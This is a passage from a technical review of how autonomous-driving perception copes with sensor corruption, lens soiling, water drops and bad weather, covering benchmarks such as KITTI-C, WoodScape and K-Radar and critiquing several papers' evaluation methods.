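Dong and colleagues altered the training data in several ways, such as deleting points or mixing parts of different scans, and found hardly any benefit. SECOND gained at most 0.8 points, while PV-RCNN lost more than 4.

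Kong and colleagues had more success with MinkUNet, a segmentation network. They varied the voxel size at random during training, because large voxels help against small shifts of the points and small ones help against stray points. They also trained two copies of the network together, one on full point clouds and the other on versions with 40% to 60% of the points removed. An extra loss penalized differences between their outputs. This lowered the mCE from 100% to 96% and left the clean mIoU almost unchanged. Mixing regions of different scans, an existing technique, lowered the mCE to 86% and raised the clean mIoU from 62.8 to 69.2. Combining all of these methods lowered the mCE to 83% but lost 1.1 points on clean data.

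A detector in a car also has to be fast. In *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (October 2026), Han, Shen and colleagues trained smaller LiDAR detectors on equal numbers of clean and corrupted scans. They used their own corrupted versions of the KITTI and ONCE datasets, with six corruptions including rain, snow and missing points.

Their method shows the network easy scans before hard ones. Seven existing detectors process the clean and corrupted versions of each scan, and a score adds up how much their results differ:

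sensitivity = mean change in confidence + mean loss of overlap + 0.5 × share of unmatched boxes

If confidence changes by 0.2 on average, the matched boxes overlap with an IoU of 0.8, and one box in five has no match, the sensitivity is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5. The network then trains on the scans in order of increasing sensitivity.

These are the results for cars on KITTI with the detector PointRCNN:

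| PointRCNN | Clean AP | Corrupted AP | Time per scan | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.7 | 61.0 | 48 ms | 408 MB |
| Full size, trained on corrupted scans | 80.0 | 64.7 | 47 ms | 408 MB |
| Compact version | 80.0 | 64.4 | 38 ms | 188 MB |

The corrupted training data explains the gain in robustness, and the compact design keeps nearly all of that gain with less than half the memory. Across both datasets, two detectors and three classes, the compact versions gained 4.0 points on average under corruption, but the results vary a lot. On KITTI, SECOND gained 0.8 points for pedestrians in corrupted scans and lost 6.1 for those in clean scans. On ONCE, PointRCNN gained 15 points for cars within 30 metres and nothing beyond 50 metres, where a corrupted scan contains few LiDAR points to learn from.

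The test uses the same six corruptions as the training, at the same severity, so it does not measure robustness to unseen corruptions or severities. The processing times come from a desktop graphics card. On ONCE, even the compact PointRCNN takes half a second per scan, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres.

### Visual foundation models and a test seen in advance

A visual foundation model is a large network trained on a very broad collection of images. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*, built the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines objects in photographs, into a fusion detector called RoboDistill. The image branch also teaches the LiDAR branch during training, but less strongly when it is unsure. These are the AP scores for cars on KITTI-C in the version by Dong and colleagues:

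| | Snow | Rain | Fog | Sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focals Conv, the starting point | 34.8 | 41.3 | 44.6 | 81.0 |
| With ordinary SAM | 58.0 | 56.8 | 69.3 | 83.2 |
| With further pretraining of SAM | 85.5 | 86.8 | 85.8 | 85.9 |

The last row is very close to the clean score of 88.1. But the further pretraining taught SAM to reconstruct clean driving images from corrupted ones, using the benchmark's own corruption types at all five severity levels, so Song and colleagues' description of the test conditions as out of distribution is no longer accurate. The middle row is the better estimate of what a foundation model contributes, and it still shows a large improvement.

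The nuScenes-C results also suggest that RoboDistill has learned the benchmark's specific corruptions. With cameras alone, its score falls only from 53.3 to 51.0 in artificial snow, while BEVFormer's falls from 41.7 to 5.7. Like the Tübingen group, Xie and colleagues advise against training on a benchmark's own corruptions.

RoboDistill improves only slightly on its predecessor, *RoboFusion* (2024), which scored 85.3 in snow and 85.5 in fog on KITTI-C. The results also include a KITTI-C score for faulty motion compensation, a corruption that KITTI-C does not contain. The score is identical to the one for nuScenes-C, so it is probably a copying error. The largest version processes 3 frames a second on a data-centre graphics card, compared with 10.8 for the detector without SAM.

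*Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025), which restores the data before detection, uses only rain, fog and strong sunlight from KITTI-C. An average over these three corruptions is not comparable with one over all 24 in the benchmark.

### How realistic the corruptions are

Dong and colleagues compared their artificial weather with real conditions in nuScenes. The LiDAR-only CenterPoint has similar mAP in artificial rain (56.1) and real rain (54.2). BEVFormer scores 25.0 in artificial rain but 44.0 in real rain, slightly more than in sunshine. The artificial rain may be too harsh for cameras, or the real rain in nuScenes may be mostly light. The detectors rank similarly in artificial and real conditions, but as with ACDC, the ranking does not show how much accuracy a detector will lose.

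In their results on real night data, much of the drop in mAP must have a cause other than darkness. BEVFormer, which uses cameras, falls from 41.9 by day to 21.2 at night, but CenterPoint also falls, from 56.7 to 31.0, and it uses LiDAR, which darkness does not affect. Some of the ten classes may be rare or absent in the night scenes.

Training on artificial corruptions helps far less in real conditions than on the benchmark. When Xie and colleagues trained DETR3D on the RoboBEV corruptions, its NDS in artificial snow rose from 19.1 to 38.3. Another detector, FCOS3D, scored 38.7 by day and 8.5 at night when trained only on daytime scenes. Adding the corruptions to its training raised the night score to 12.5, which recovered 13% of the difference.

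Some of the simulations are also physically crude. Robo3D imitates motion blur by moving every LiDAR point independently, whereas real movement shifts neighbouring points together. It imitates dirt by deleting random beams all the way round the car, although a patch of dirt would normally block only some directions. In nuScenes-C by Dong and colleagues, the LiDAR fog has a physical density but the camera fog comes from an image filter, so the fog may differ between the two sensors. MultiCorrupt avoids this by giving both sensors the same visibility of 300, 150 or 50 metres. However, its heaviest snowfall is 70 millimetres per hour, nearly ten times the maximum in nuScenes-C.

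RoboBEV's most severe camera failure leaves one of six cameras working. Five black images are easy to detect, and the car should then stop, so its detector's accuracy hardly matters. A fault is harder to detect when the camera still delivers a plausible but degraded image.

Most of the tests also apply one fault at a time, a limitation Kong and colleagues acknowledge. A winter drive can combine snowfall, a wet road, salt on the lens and slush on the LiDAR window. When Dong and colleagues added noise to both sensors of Focals Conv at once, it did worse than LiDAR-only detectors, although it had done well with noise in either sensor alone.

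## The WoodScape soiling data and dirt or water on the lens

A camera with mud on a third of its lens still captures the rest of the scene normally, so software cannot treat it like one that has failed. Because the camera focuses on objects metres away, dirt on the lens appears as a smudge with soft edges. Light from any distant point enters through the whole opening of the lens. If the opening is 2 millimetres wide, a speck 1 millimetre across blocks a quarter of that light and only dims the scene behind it, while a 5-millimetre splash of mud hides part of the scene completely. A water drop acts as a second lens and distorts the scene behind it.

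Mud on the lens hides near and distant objects equally, whereas fog hides distant ones first. Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues (2019) note in *Let's Get Dirty* that, unlike bad weather, dirt usually stays in the same part of the image from frame to frame and can be removed with a washer.

### Four fisheye cameras

The cameras used for parking and slow manoeuvres sit on the outside of the car, exposed to mud and spray, while the main forward camera usually sits behind the windscreen, where the wipers keep its view clear. *WoodScape* (Yogamani, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) provides recordings from four such exterior cameras on cars in the United States, Europe and China. Each camera has a fisheye lens with a 190-degree horizontal view. Most of the team worked for the car-parts supplier Valeo.

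The dataset includes 5,000 images labelled for soiling, the industry's word for dirt, water or ice on a lens. Natural splashes of mud are rare, so the engineers applied random patterns of dirt to the lenses, drove for a while and started again with a new pattern. Annotators drew polygons around the soiled areas and labelled each area "opaque" if nothing behind it was recognisable, or "transparent" if the scene behind it was blurred but its colours still showed. Water often counts as opaque under this definition. Later versions of the labels have four classes: clean, transparent, semi-transparent and opaque.

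### When to wash the lens

*SoilingNet* (Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues, 2019) trained a small network on Valeo's full collection of 76,448 images. The network shares its backbone with the car's object detector and segmentation network, so it needs little extra computing power. One version classifies the whole image, and another classifies each tile of 64 by 64 pixels.

The network's output can trigger a nozzle that sprays warm water on the lens to clean it and melt ice. The water tank is small, so false alarms waste a limited supply. The tile version found about 99% of soiled tiles, but between 29% and 41% of the tiles it flagged were clean, depending on the camera.

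The car can also use the output to identify which parts of the image are unreliable. Clean areas may still be usable, but a convolutional network combines information from across the image, so a soiled patch could affect its results elsewhere. Uřičář and colleagues note that nobody had studied this effect.

*TiledSoilingNet* (Das, Křížek and colleagues, 2020) estimates the share of each image tile that every class covers, so an engineer can set a washing threshold for opaque dirt alone. Earlier versions of the system gave each tile a single class and started the washer if most tiles were soiled. A tile that scored 47% clean, 35% opaque, 13% semi-transparent and 5% transparent counted as clean, even though the three kinds of soiling together made up 53%.

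Das and colleagues collected 105,987 images and divided each into 16 tiles. When they tested how well the network predicted the most common class in each tile, it labelled 9% of clean tiles as soiled and fewer than 1% of soiled tiles as clean. It identified 89% of opaque tiles correctly but only 58% of transparent ones, mostly because it overestimated how bad the soiling was.

The network often mistook clouds and sun glare for opaque dirt. Video should help, because dried mud stays in the same place in the image while the scene moves as the car drives. *Raindrops on Windshield* (Soboleva and Shipitko, 2021) uses image sequences to detect drops on a windscreen, and comes with a published dataset of 8,190 images, 3,390 of which contain raindrops.

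### Accuracy figures that are too good

After training on all four cameras, the whole-image version of SoilingNet classified 99.8% of images correctly. This is hard to believe, because the test set has 15,291 images but the published results cover 64,042. Those results include 29,354 clean images, exactly the number in the training and test sets combined, so the network was probably tested largely on images it had trained on. Yogamani and colleagues reported only 84.5% for a similar network.

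When SoilingNet was trained only on the front and rear cameras, it labelled 30% of all clean images as soiled. It had made almost no such errors on the front and rear cameras, so nearly all the errors must be on images from the side cameras. That would mean false alarms on about 60% of the side cameras' clean images. A manufacturer that moves a camera would probably have to collect new training data.

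Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025), in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, also found problems in the public images. The images come in runs of seven or eight consecutive frames, and the official split puts frames from the same run into both the training and test sets. A network can therefore score well by memorizing a particular splash of mud. The labels were clearly wrong in 685 images, ambiguous in 519 and inconsistent between similar scenes in about 1,375, together more than half of the dataset.

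Beránek and colleagues made a new split that keeps each run together. On its 497 test images, the best of nine segmentation networks classified 94.0% of pixels correctly. Comparing this with TiledSoilingNet's 87.4% doesn't support their conclusion that segmentation is better. They assumed the older network's tiles were 4 by 4 pixels, but Das and colleagues divided the image into a 4 by 4 grid of tiles. The test images also differ. The 94.0% also partly measures agreement with faulty labels, because Beránek and colleagues corrected only the training and validation data.

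### What dirt and water cost

*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) tested object detectors on KITTI images with pictures of dirt, scratches and water drops laid over them. The table gives the range of AP for cars across the four detectors that use a single camera:

| On the lens | Pictures tested | Average AP | AP with the worst picture |
|---|---|---|---|
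| Nothing | – | 86–89 | – |
| Dirt | 36 | 84–88 | 74–78 |
| Scratches | 16 | 82–87 | 60–72 |
| Water drops | 5 | 67–74 | 21–41 |

Ice and condensation also severely reduced performance when they covered much of the image. The effect depends heavily on the picture chosen, so the averages are a poor guide to the effect of typical dirt. *Worsening Perception* (2021) found that a few very light drops on a real lens made no measurable difference.

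Because AP treats frames independently, it also understates the danger of dirt. If mud covers 5% of the image, a detector may lose only about 5% of its detections, but it loses them in the same place in every frame. A cyclist riding alongside the car at the same speed could stay hidden for many seconds.

Segmentation seems to suffer more. Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues added artificial dirt to WoodScape images and measured the mIoU of DeepLabv3+:

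| Training images | Clean test images | Soiled test images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 56.6 | 34.8 |
| Soiled | 52.1 | 48.2 |

The network trained on soiled images learned to fill in the classes behind the dirt because its labels came from the clean originals. This raises the score, but the filled-in classes are guesses. The network can reasonably extend a road behind a patch of mud, but it can't detect a child hidden there.

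In 3D perception, *Occluded nuScenes* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) simulated dirt, wet lenses, scratches and WoodScape's soiling patterns on all six nuScenes cameras. SimpleBEV's IoU for vehicles fell from 47.4 to 34.3, and BEVFusion's mAP fell from 56.6 to 48.6. The published scores do not separate dirt from water or light soiling from heavy. The simulated WoodScape patterns are also much milder than the originals, because the program only blurs the marked areas, which turns opaque mud into a thin haze.

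### Generating dirt

Real soiled images have no clean version for comparison, and labelling them is slow. Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues therefore generated dirt with CycleGAN, a method that learns from a set of clean images and a set of soiled ones without needing the same scene in both. One network adds dirt, another removes it, and training penalises them if an image that passes through both differs from the original.

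CycleGAN alters the whole image, including areas that should stay clean. To prevent this, a segmentation network finds the generated dirt and produces a mask m, which is 1 in the middle of a patch and falls to 0 at its blurred edge. The program then combines the two images:

soiled image = (1 − m) × clean image + m × generated image

The mask also serves as the label. A second method, DirtyGAN, creates a new dirt pattern by blending the shapes of two real ones, then adds dirt only inside that pattern.

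The generated images helped a network find real dirt. These are its accuracies on 2,000 real images:

| Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8,000 generated | 47.4% |
| 8,000 real | 74.0% |
| Real, plus flipped and contrast-altered copies (16,000) | 78.2% |
| 8,000 real and 8,000 generated | 91.7% |

Generated dirt adds variety that simple alterations do not, though it evidently cannot replace real dirt. The size of the gain is less certain. In SoilingNet, generated images raised the share of soiling detected by only 3 percentage points, from 55% to 58%, with no change in false alarms. If the generator had learned from frames in the same runs as the test images, it could also have passed on patterns from the test set. The experiment measures only whether a network can find dirt, not whether training on generated dirt helps it recognise pedestrians through real dirt. The 48.2 mIoU above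 does not show this either, because it comes from artificial dirt.

### Water drops and image restoration

Porav, Bruls and Newman (2019), in *I Can See Clearly Now*, built a camera rig that records a clean image alongside each image with water drops. They mounted two cameras 29 millimetres apart behind a transparent chamber with two compartments. A nozzle sprayed water into one compartment while the other stayed dry. Driving around Oxford, they recorded about 50,000 pairs of images and used some of them to train a network that removes drops.

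They then compared this network with the alternative of retraining the segmentation network on images with drops. The scores are IoU for road markings and mIoU for Cityscapes:

| | Clear lens | Drops | Drops, retrained | Drops removed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road markings, real drops | 59.4 | 39.6 | 43.4 | 54.4 |
| Road markings, simulated drops | 59.4 | 28.7 | 54.1 | 56.9 |
| Cityscapes, simulated drops | 69.2 | 40.5 | 61.1 | 65.1 |

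Restoration recovered three quarters of the loss from real drops, far more than dehazing recovered in real fog. This may be partly because a drop bends much of the light instead of blocking it, so some of the information is still in the image. The network had also trained on drops from the same apparatus. Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues object that water dripping slowly down a pane does not resemble rain hitting a lens hard.

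For road markings, retraining recovered over 80% of the loss from simulated drops but only 19% of the loss from real ones. An engineer who tested only on simulated drops would have greatly overestimated the benefit of retraining.

### LiDAR covers and radar housings

A laser pulse passes through the scanner's cover on the way out and on the way back. If a film of dirt lets through 70% of the light, the echo has only 49% of its normal strength. Since echoes weaken with the square of the distance, a surface that the scanner could just detect at 100 metres in clear air must now be within 70 metres. Drops can do more harm because they also bend the narrow beam, and dew can blind some scanners completely.

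A thick patch of dirt on a LiDAR's cover removes all points in one direction. This is dangerous because a LiDAR also receives no echo from open sky or a very distant surface, so software could mistake the gap for free space. Kumar and colleagues provide a program that deletes all points within a chosen angle, such as 30 or 90 degrees. This imitates a dirty cover better than Robo3D's random deletion of beams, but they report no separate scores for it.

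Radar loses less range when its cover blocks the same share of the signal, because the echo from a small object falls with the fourth power of distance. A cover that lets through 70% of the power each way reduces a range of 100 metres to about 84. Water strongly absorbs and reflects radar waves, so slush on the cover is worse than dry dust.

The effect of spray from other vehicles varies widely between sensors. In the road tests of *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021), radar detected the vehicle ahead throughout. Water on the windscreen blocked the sensors behind it, and at close range the cleaning system could not clear it fast enough. A roof-mounted LiDAR stayed free of drops because its whole housing rotates and flung the water off, but spray in the air still caused false points.

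A LiDAR can also detect contamination on its own cover. James, Puhlfürst and colleagues (2018), in *Classification of LIDAR Sensor Contaminations with Deep Neural Networks*, explain that a system that underestimates the sensor's performance discards good data, while one that overestimates it may cause an accident. *Detektion und Klassifizierung unterschiedlicher Bedeckungen auf Abschlussscheiben von LiDAR-Sensoren*, a German study of deposits on LiDAR covers, develops detection methods that can trigger an automatic washer.

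### Washing, restoring, masking or stopping

Washing is the best response where it works, because it restores the lost information. Ultrasonic cleaners shake drops off the lens, but *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) prices them at over 100 euros per camera and proposes compressed air instead. Water-repellent sprays are cheap but wear off. Washing can't remove dust on the image sensor. Possenti and colleagues add that it also can't repair seals corroded by salt, which let water into the housing.

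Tesla's customer cars generally lack washers for their side and rear cameras, according to *特斯拉Cybercab侧视摄像头配备喷淋清洗装置，解决自动驾驶大痛点* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Owners who drive in winter often see warnings about blocked cameras. Even a brief blockage can switch off the driver-assistance system, and the driver usually has to stop and wipe the lens by hand. Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel, cannot rely on a driver to do this, and a test version has washers on its side cameras.

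Restoration needs no moving parts, but it cannot recover anything behind opaque mud. The network by Porav and colleagues also processed only about one full-size image per second on a graphics card of the time. *SoildNet* (2019) questions whether such methods can run in real time on a car's low-power chips.

Masking means ignoring the soiled region and relying on the rest of the image or on other sensors. Some fusion networks estimate each pixel's reliability to do this. The system has to treat the masked region as unknown, not empty. The region can also be large: if the image is divided into 16 tiles, each covers roughly 48 degrees of a fisheye camera's view, or more than 4 metres of width at a distance of 5 metres, which is enough to hide several pedestrians.

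If washing fails and no other sensor covers the hidden area, the car has to slow down or stop. Behind a truck on a wet motorway, dropping back may be enough, because less spray then reaches the sensors. In a car that depends on its driver, the warning has to come early enough for the driver to react. Whether warnings come early enough is one of the issues in the US investigation of Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust.

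## K-Radar and the fusion of camera, LiDAR and radar in bad weather

When mud hides a cyclist from a car's camera, the car can still brake in time if another sensor detects the cyclist. This is the main safety argument for sensor fusion, and it depends on the sensors rarely failing at the same moment. In bad weather they may fail together, because fog, snow and spray degrade both cameras and LiDARs.

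### Early, feature-level and late fusion

Early fusion combines the raw measurements before a network processes them. One method projects the LiDAR points into the camera image, so that some pixels have a distance as well as a colour. In feature-level fusion, each sensor has its own backbone and the network combines their features, often on a bird's-eye view map. BEVFusion, which did very badly without LiDAR in the tests with artificial corruptions, uses feature-level fusion. Late fusion runs a complete detector for each sensor and merges the predicted boxes.

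If the camera detector and the LiDAR detector each give a distant pedestrian a confidence of 0.3, and both discard boxes below 0.5, late fusion has nothing to merge and the car misses the pedestrian. A feature-level network receives both sets of features and can learn that two weak signals in the same place usually come from a real person. But it also learns to depend on both signals. If the LiDAR fails, the network may produce nonsense, while late fusion still has the camera's boxes.

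### Why average miss rates mislead

Suppose it is foggy 5% of the time, and that within each kind of weather the two sensors miss objects independently of each other:

| | In fog | Otherwise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera misses | 80% | 5% | 8.75% |
| LiDAR misses | 60% | 2% | 4.9% |
| Both miss | 48% | 0.1% | 2.5% |

Multiplying the two sensors' average miss rates gives a joint miss rate of 0.43%, but the two sensors miss the same object in 2.5% of cases, almost six times as often. Fog impairs both sensors, and 96% of the joint misses happen in it. The real joint miss rate would be even higher, because small, dark, distant objects are difficult for both sensors in any weather.

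A third sensor is most useful if it works in fog. Adding another LiDAR with the same miss rates would reduce the share of objects that every sensor misses to 1.4%. Adding a radar that misses 20% of objects in any weather would reduce it to 0.5%, even though the radar's average miss rate is four times the LiDAR's.

The calculation counts an object as detected if any sensor detects it. A car that braked by this rule would also brake for every sensor's false alarms, so a real system has to decide which sensor to rely on.

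### Seeing Through Fog

Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2019) used measurements of the sensor data to guide this decision in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*. They recorded the Seeing Through Fog dataset in Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland in February and December 2019. Their car had ordinary cameras, two LiDARs, a radar, a thermal camera and a gated camera, which lights the scene with laser flashes and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen distance returns. This keeps out most of the light that nearby fog scatters back.

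Even on these winter drives, bad weather was fairly rare. The labelled frames include 5,500 in clear weather and 4,000 in snow or rain, but only 1,000 in light fog and 1,000 in dense fog, which they define as visibility below 100 metres. They therefore trained only on clear weather, by day and by night, and kept the bad weather for testing. During training, they randomly switched off each sensor's data half the time, so the network could not rely on any single sensor.

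The network also receives the entropy of each sensor's data, a measure of how varied the values are. For a patch of 16 by 16 pixels,

entropy = −Σ p(i) × log₂ p(i)

where p(i) is the share of the patch's pixels with value i. A patch of uniform grey fog has an entropy of 0. If half of the pixels have one value and half another, the entropy is 1, and if all 256 pixels differ, it is 8. The network converts the entropy into weights between 0 and 1 and multiplies the sensor's features by them, so it can suppress a camera region that shows only fog.

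Entropy is an imperfect guide because random noise also has high entropy. The network can learn from noisy night images to account for some of this noise, but its training data included no snowflakes or fog echoes.

The table gives the AP for cars of moderate difficulty. The fusion networks use the ordinary camera, gated camera, LiDAR and radar:

| Network | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
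|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion with entropy | 85.6 | 88.0 | 81.5 | 83.7 |
| Same design without entropy | 80.3 | 81.1 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Features combined just before the boxes | 78.0 | 78.7 | 68.5 | 75.3 |
| Raw data combined at the start | 76.6 | 78.2 | 69.2 | 73.7 |
| Camera only | 75.8 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 74.4 |
| LiDAR only | 57.3 | 54.8 | 25.2 | 52.3 |
| Radar only | 8.5 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 11.0 |

In dense fog, the two simpler fusion networks score 9 to 10 points lower than the camera alone. They were trained in clear weather, where the sensors agree, and the LiDAR data caused errors in fog. The network with entropy weighting scores 3 points higher than the camera. The version without entropy weighting is also far ahead of simple fusion, so most of the advantage comes from letting the sensor branches exchange features at several depths. Entropy weighting adds 4.2 points in dense fog and 5.3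 in clear weather, so for these cars it seems to help generally rather than specifically in fog. For the hardest cars, it adds 7.3 points in snow or rain but only 1.6 in clear weather.

The camera's score does not fall in dense fog, probably for the same reasons as in ACDC. Bijelic and colleagues point out that scenes in bad weather can be simpler, and cars hidden by fog may have no label.

*Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* reports a more extreme failure of fusion. It tested 3D detectors trained on KITTI on 442 of these foggy recordings. The camera–LiDAR detector Focals Conv fell from an AP of 85.9 on KITTI to 4.3, while six LiDAR-only detectors scored between 13 and 30. The sensors and country also differed from KITTI's, so fog explains only part of the drop, but the LiDAR-only detectors were also tested on data from a new scanner.

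### Radar against LiDAR in K-Radar

The radar in *Seeing Through Fog* reported at most 100 points per measurement and no height, so it was a poor test of what radar can do. In *K-Radar*, Paek, Kong and Wijaya (2022) used a 4D radar and kept its full output. They recorded 58 sequences in South Korea and did most of the bad-weather driving in the snowy province of Gangwon.

For every frame, the radar used in K-Radar measures the echo's power at 64 relative speeds, 256 distances, 107 horizontal angles and 37 vertical angles, a total of 65 million values. Most car radars pass on only the points that stand out from their surroundings, which saves memory but can discard a weak echo from a pedestrian. The K-Radar network, RTNH, instead starts from the strongest 10% of the values. Without the height information, the 3D AP for cars fell from 47.4 to 40.1.

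Paek and colleagues compared RTNH with the LiDAR detector PointPillars. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weather-Conditioned Branch Routing for Robust LiDAR-Radar 3D Object Detection*, later published scores for RTNH with each of the two sensors, which is a fairer comparison. All scores are 3D AP for cars at an IoU threshold of 0.3:

| Sensor and network | Normal | Fog | Rain | Sleet | Light snow | Heavy snow |
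|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar, RTNH (Paek and colleagues) | 49.9 | 52.8 | 42.0 | 41.5 | 50.6 | 44.5 |
| LiDAR, PointPillars (Paek and colleagues) | 52.3 | 42.2 | 44.5 | 22.7 | 40.6 | 29.7 |
| Radar, RTNH (Li and colleagues) | 37.6 | 41.2 | 29.2 | 49.1 | 63.9 | 43.1 |
| LiDAR, RTNH (Li and colleagues) | 73.1 | 84.8 | 64.5 | 53.4 | 80.3 | 52.9 |

In the original comparison, LiDAR loses more than half of its accuracy in sleet, while radar loses about a sixth. When both sensors use the same network, LiDAR is ahead in every condition, though its lead shrinks from 36 points in normal weather to 4 in sleet and 10 in heavy snow. The evidence therefore suggests that bad weather harms radar less than LiDAR, but not that radar detects cars better in bad weather. The two papers' settings or labels must differ, because PointPillars scores 55.2 in heavy snow in the later paper, nearly twice its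 original score.

Much of the LiDAR's loss came from snow and ice on its cover rather than from precipitation in the air. After five minutes of driving in heavy snow, snow had built up on the front of the sensors, and sleet formed a layer of frost on the LiDAR. Rain ran off, and light snow hardly accumulated. A wiper or heater might therefore recover much of the loss, and Paek and colleagues suggest wipers.

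Comparing one sensor's scores across weather conditions is less informative. Detectors often score higher in K-Radar's bad weather than in its normal weather. *L4DR* (2024), which introduces a LiDAR–radar detector of the same name, suggests that this is because the labelled objects differ. The normal drives include alleys full of parked cars, while all the foggy drives took place by day on mountain roads or in roadside parking spaces.

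### Teaching a network which pixels to trust

Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026) found in *RAF* that adding a camera to a detector that already combines LiDAR and radar often made detection worse in bad weather. Snow or water covered parts of the image, and the network processed these parts as if they showed the road. A camera should otherwise help, because in severe weather both LiDAR and radar may return only a few points from a car.

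Their remedy, Reliability-Aware Fusion (RAF), estimates how far to trust each pixel. Nobody has labelled K-Radar's images pixel by pixel for this purpose, so they started by labelling whole sequences, which takes much less work. Of the 58 sequences, they labelled 21 "clean" (the image is unobstructed), 9 "noisy" (snow, rain or fog hides everything) and 28 "mixed".

The model projects each voxel that contains LiDAR or radar data into the image and measures how similar its features are to those of the pixel there. Training pushes this similarity towards 1 in clean images and towards 0 in noisy ones. In an image partly obscured by snow, the similarity should then be high in the clear areas and low in the obscured ones. Because a slight misalignment of the sensors would spoil the comparison, the model looks for the best match within a window of 5 by 5 positions.

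These similarities serve as labels for a small network that learns to predict a reliability R, between 0 and 1, from the image alone. In the car, the detector only has to run this small network and scale the camera features:

scaled feature = feature × (0.2 + 0.8 × R)

A fully trusted pixel keeps its whole value, one with a reliability of 0.5 keeps 60%, and an untrusted one keeps 20%.

Park and colleagues added a camera to two LiDAR–radar detectors, L4DR and 3D-LRF, whose existing backbones they left unchanged. The scores are AP for cars in bird's-eye view, at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

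| Detector | Clean | Mixed | Noisy | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 | 77.5 |
| L4DR with camera | 80.2 | 78.1 | 55.6 | 78.6 |
| L4DR with camera and RAF | 80.4 | 82.1 | 59.0 | 82.0 |
| 3D-LRF | 68.8 | 73.0 | 38.8 | 64.5 |
| 3D-LRF with camera | 70.4 | 65.5 | 30.8 | 68.3 |
| 3D-LRF with camera and RAF | 72.2 | 74.5 | 38.4 | 71.0 |

RAF's benefit is clearest on the mixed images, where the camera lowers 3D-LRF's score by 7.5 points without RAF and raises it by 1.5 points with RAF. When the whole image is obscured, the camera can't help, so RAF can only bring the score back to about what it was without a camera.

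The largest published gains are 6.5 points in bird's-eye view and 7.4 in 3D, both for 3D-LRF over all conditions. Within any one of the three visibility groups, 3D-LRF gains at most 3.4 points in bird's-eye view and 3.6 in 3D. The overall gain can exceed the gain in every group because the overall AP ranks the boxes from all recordings in one list, so it also rises when confidence scores become more comparable between conditions. More comparable scores are useful in a car with a fixed confidence threshold, but the gains within each group better show how much the camera helps in given conditions.

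The results by weather are less regular. These are L4DR's 3D scores:

| | Normal | Overcast | Fog | Rain | Sleet | Light snow | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No camera | 53.0 | 64.1 | 73.2 | 53.8 | 46.2 | 52.4 | 37.0 |
| Camera | 58.2 | 53.6 | 71.5 | 55.9 | 36.6 | 46.6 | 35.3 |
| Camera and RAF | 59.4 | 67.6 | 79.3 | 53.3 | 45.9 | 56.3 | 37.8 |

RAF gains 6 points in fog but almost nothing in sleet and heavy snow, where LiDAR also performs worst and fails together with the camera, as in the invented fog example. The ordinary camera's loss of 10 points under an overcast sky is very unlikely to be due to the weather. Only two of the 58 sequences are overcast, so chance probably plays a large part.

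Without this supervision, the network had to learn the reliabilities from detection errors alone, and L4DR's overall score in bird's-eye view fell from 78.6 to 76.4, below its score without a camera. This is possibly because detection errors can rarely be traced to the pixels that caused them. Adding the camera also slows L4DR from 5.4 to 4.2 frames per second.

*Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* (Paek and Kong, 2025) reports a 3D AP of 73.6 on K-Radar, higher than the 57.4 for L4DR with RAF on what appears to be the same test. Its network converts each sensor's features into a common format and gives more weight to the sensors that deliver usable data at each location. During training, the network must detect objects with each of the seven combinations of the three sensors, from camera only to all three. This addresses the weakness BEVFusion showed when it lost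 LiDAR input.

### Choosing sensors by weather

A simpler idea is to recognise the weather and rely on the sensors that suit it. The network by Li and colleagues has a LiDAR branch, a radar branch and a branch that combines the two, and it weights them using a camera image and a text description of the scene. In one normal scene, the LiDAR branch had a weight of 38% and the radar branch 13%. In a scene with heavy snow, they had 17% and 21%, with the combined branch making up the rest in both cases.

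At an IoU threshold of 0.5, this network reached a 3D AP of 43.5, compared with 37.8 for RTNH with LiDAR alone. In sleet, it did slightly worse than LiDAR alone (30.5 against 31.4). Li and colleagues call their result the state of the art, but their comparison leaves out L4DR, which scores 53.5.

It is also doubtful that knowing the weather produces the gain. Two extra training objectives teach the network to recognise the weather and to weight the branches according to it. Removing both lowered the score only from 43.5 to 43.0, while removing either one alone lowered it to about 30. A plausible explanation is unstable training, which would make single runs weak evidence. The paper does not explain where a moving car would get the text description.

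Weather is only an indirect sign of how well a sensor works. In K-Radar, the LiDAR worked in light snow but failed when ice covered it, and a heated LiDAR might have worked in both conditions. Entropy and RAF's reliability estimate depend on the sensor data, so they could also respond to mud on a sensor on a sunny day. But RAF estimates reliability only for the camera, and Park and colleagues leave LiDAR and radar to future work.

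### What radar cannot do

Radar could still detect objects when camera and LiDAR fail together, but its measurements are coarse. K-Radar's radar has an angular resolution of 1 degree, or 0.9 metres at 50 metres. At that distance, a car seen from behind is about two resolution cells wide, and a pedestrian less than one. The LiDAR on the same vehicle places its points 0.16 metres apart at the same distance. *ESAFusion* (2026) notes that radar-only detectors generally score lower than LiDAR-based ones because radar points are sparse, noisy and irregular. On nuScenes, whose radars do not measure height, Paek and colleagues report a best mAP of 4.9 for radar alone and 69.7 for LiDAR.

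Radar returns so few points that it is hard to tell what an object is. *Refining Roadside 4D Radar Vehicle Classification Using Point-Cloud Dispersion* (2026) focuses on keeping roadside radars from confusing cars with motorcycles. For automatic braking, confusing a harmless metal object with a stopped car is more dangerous.

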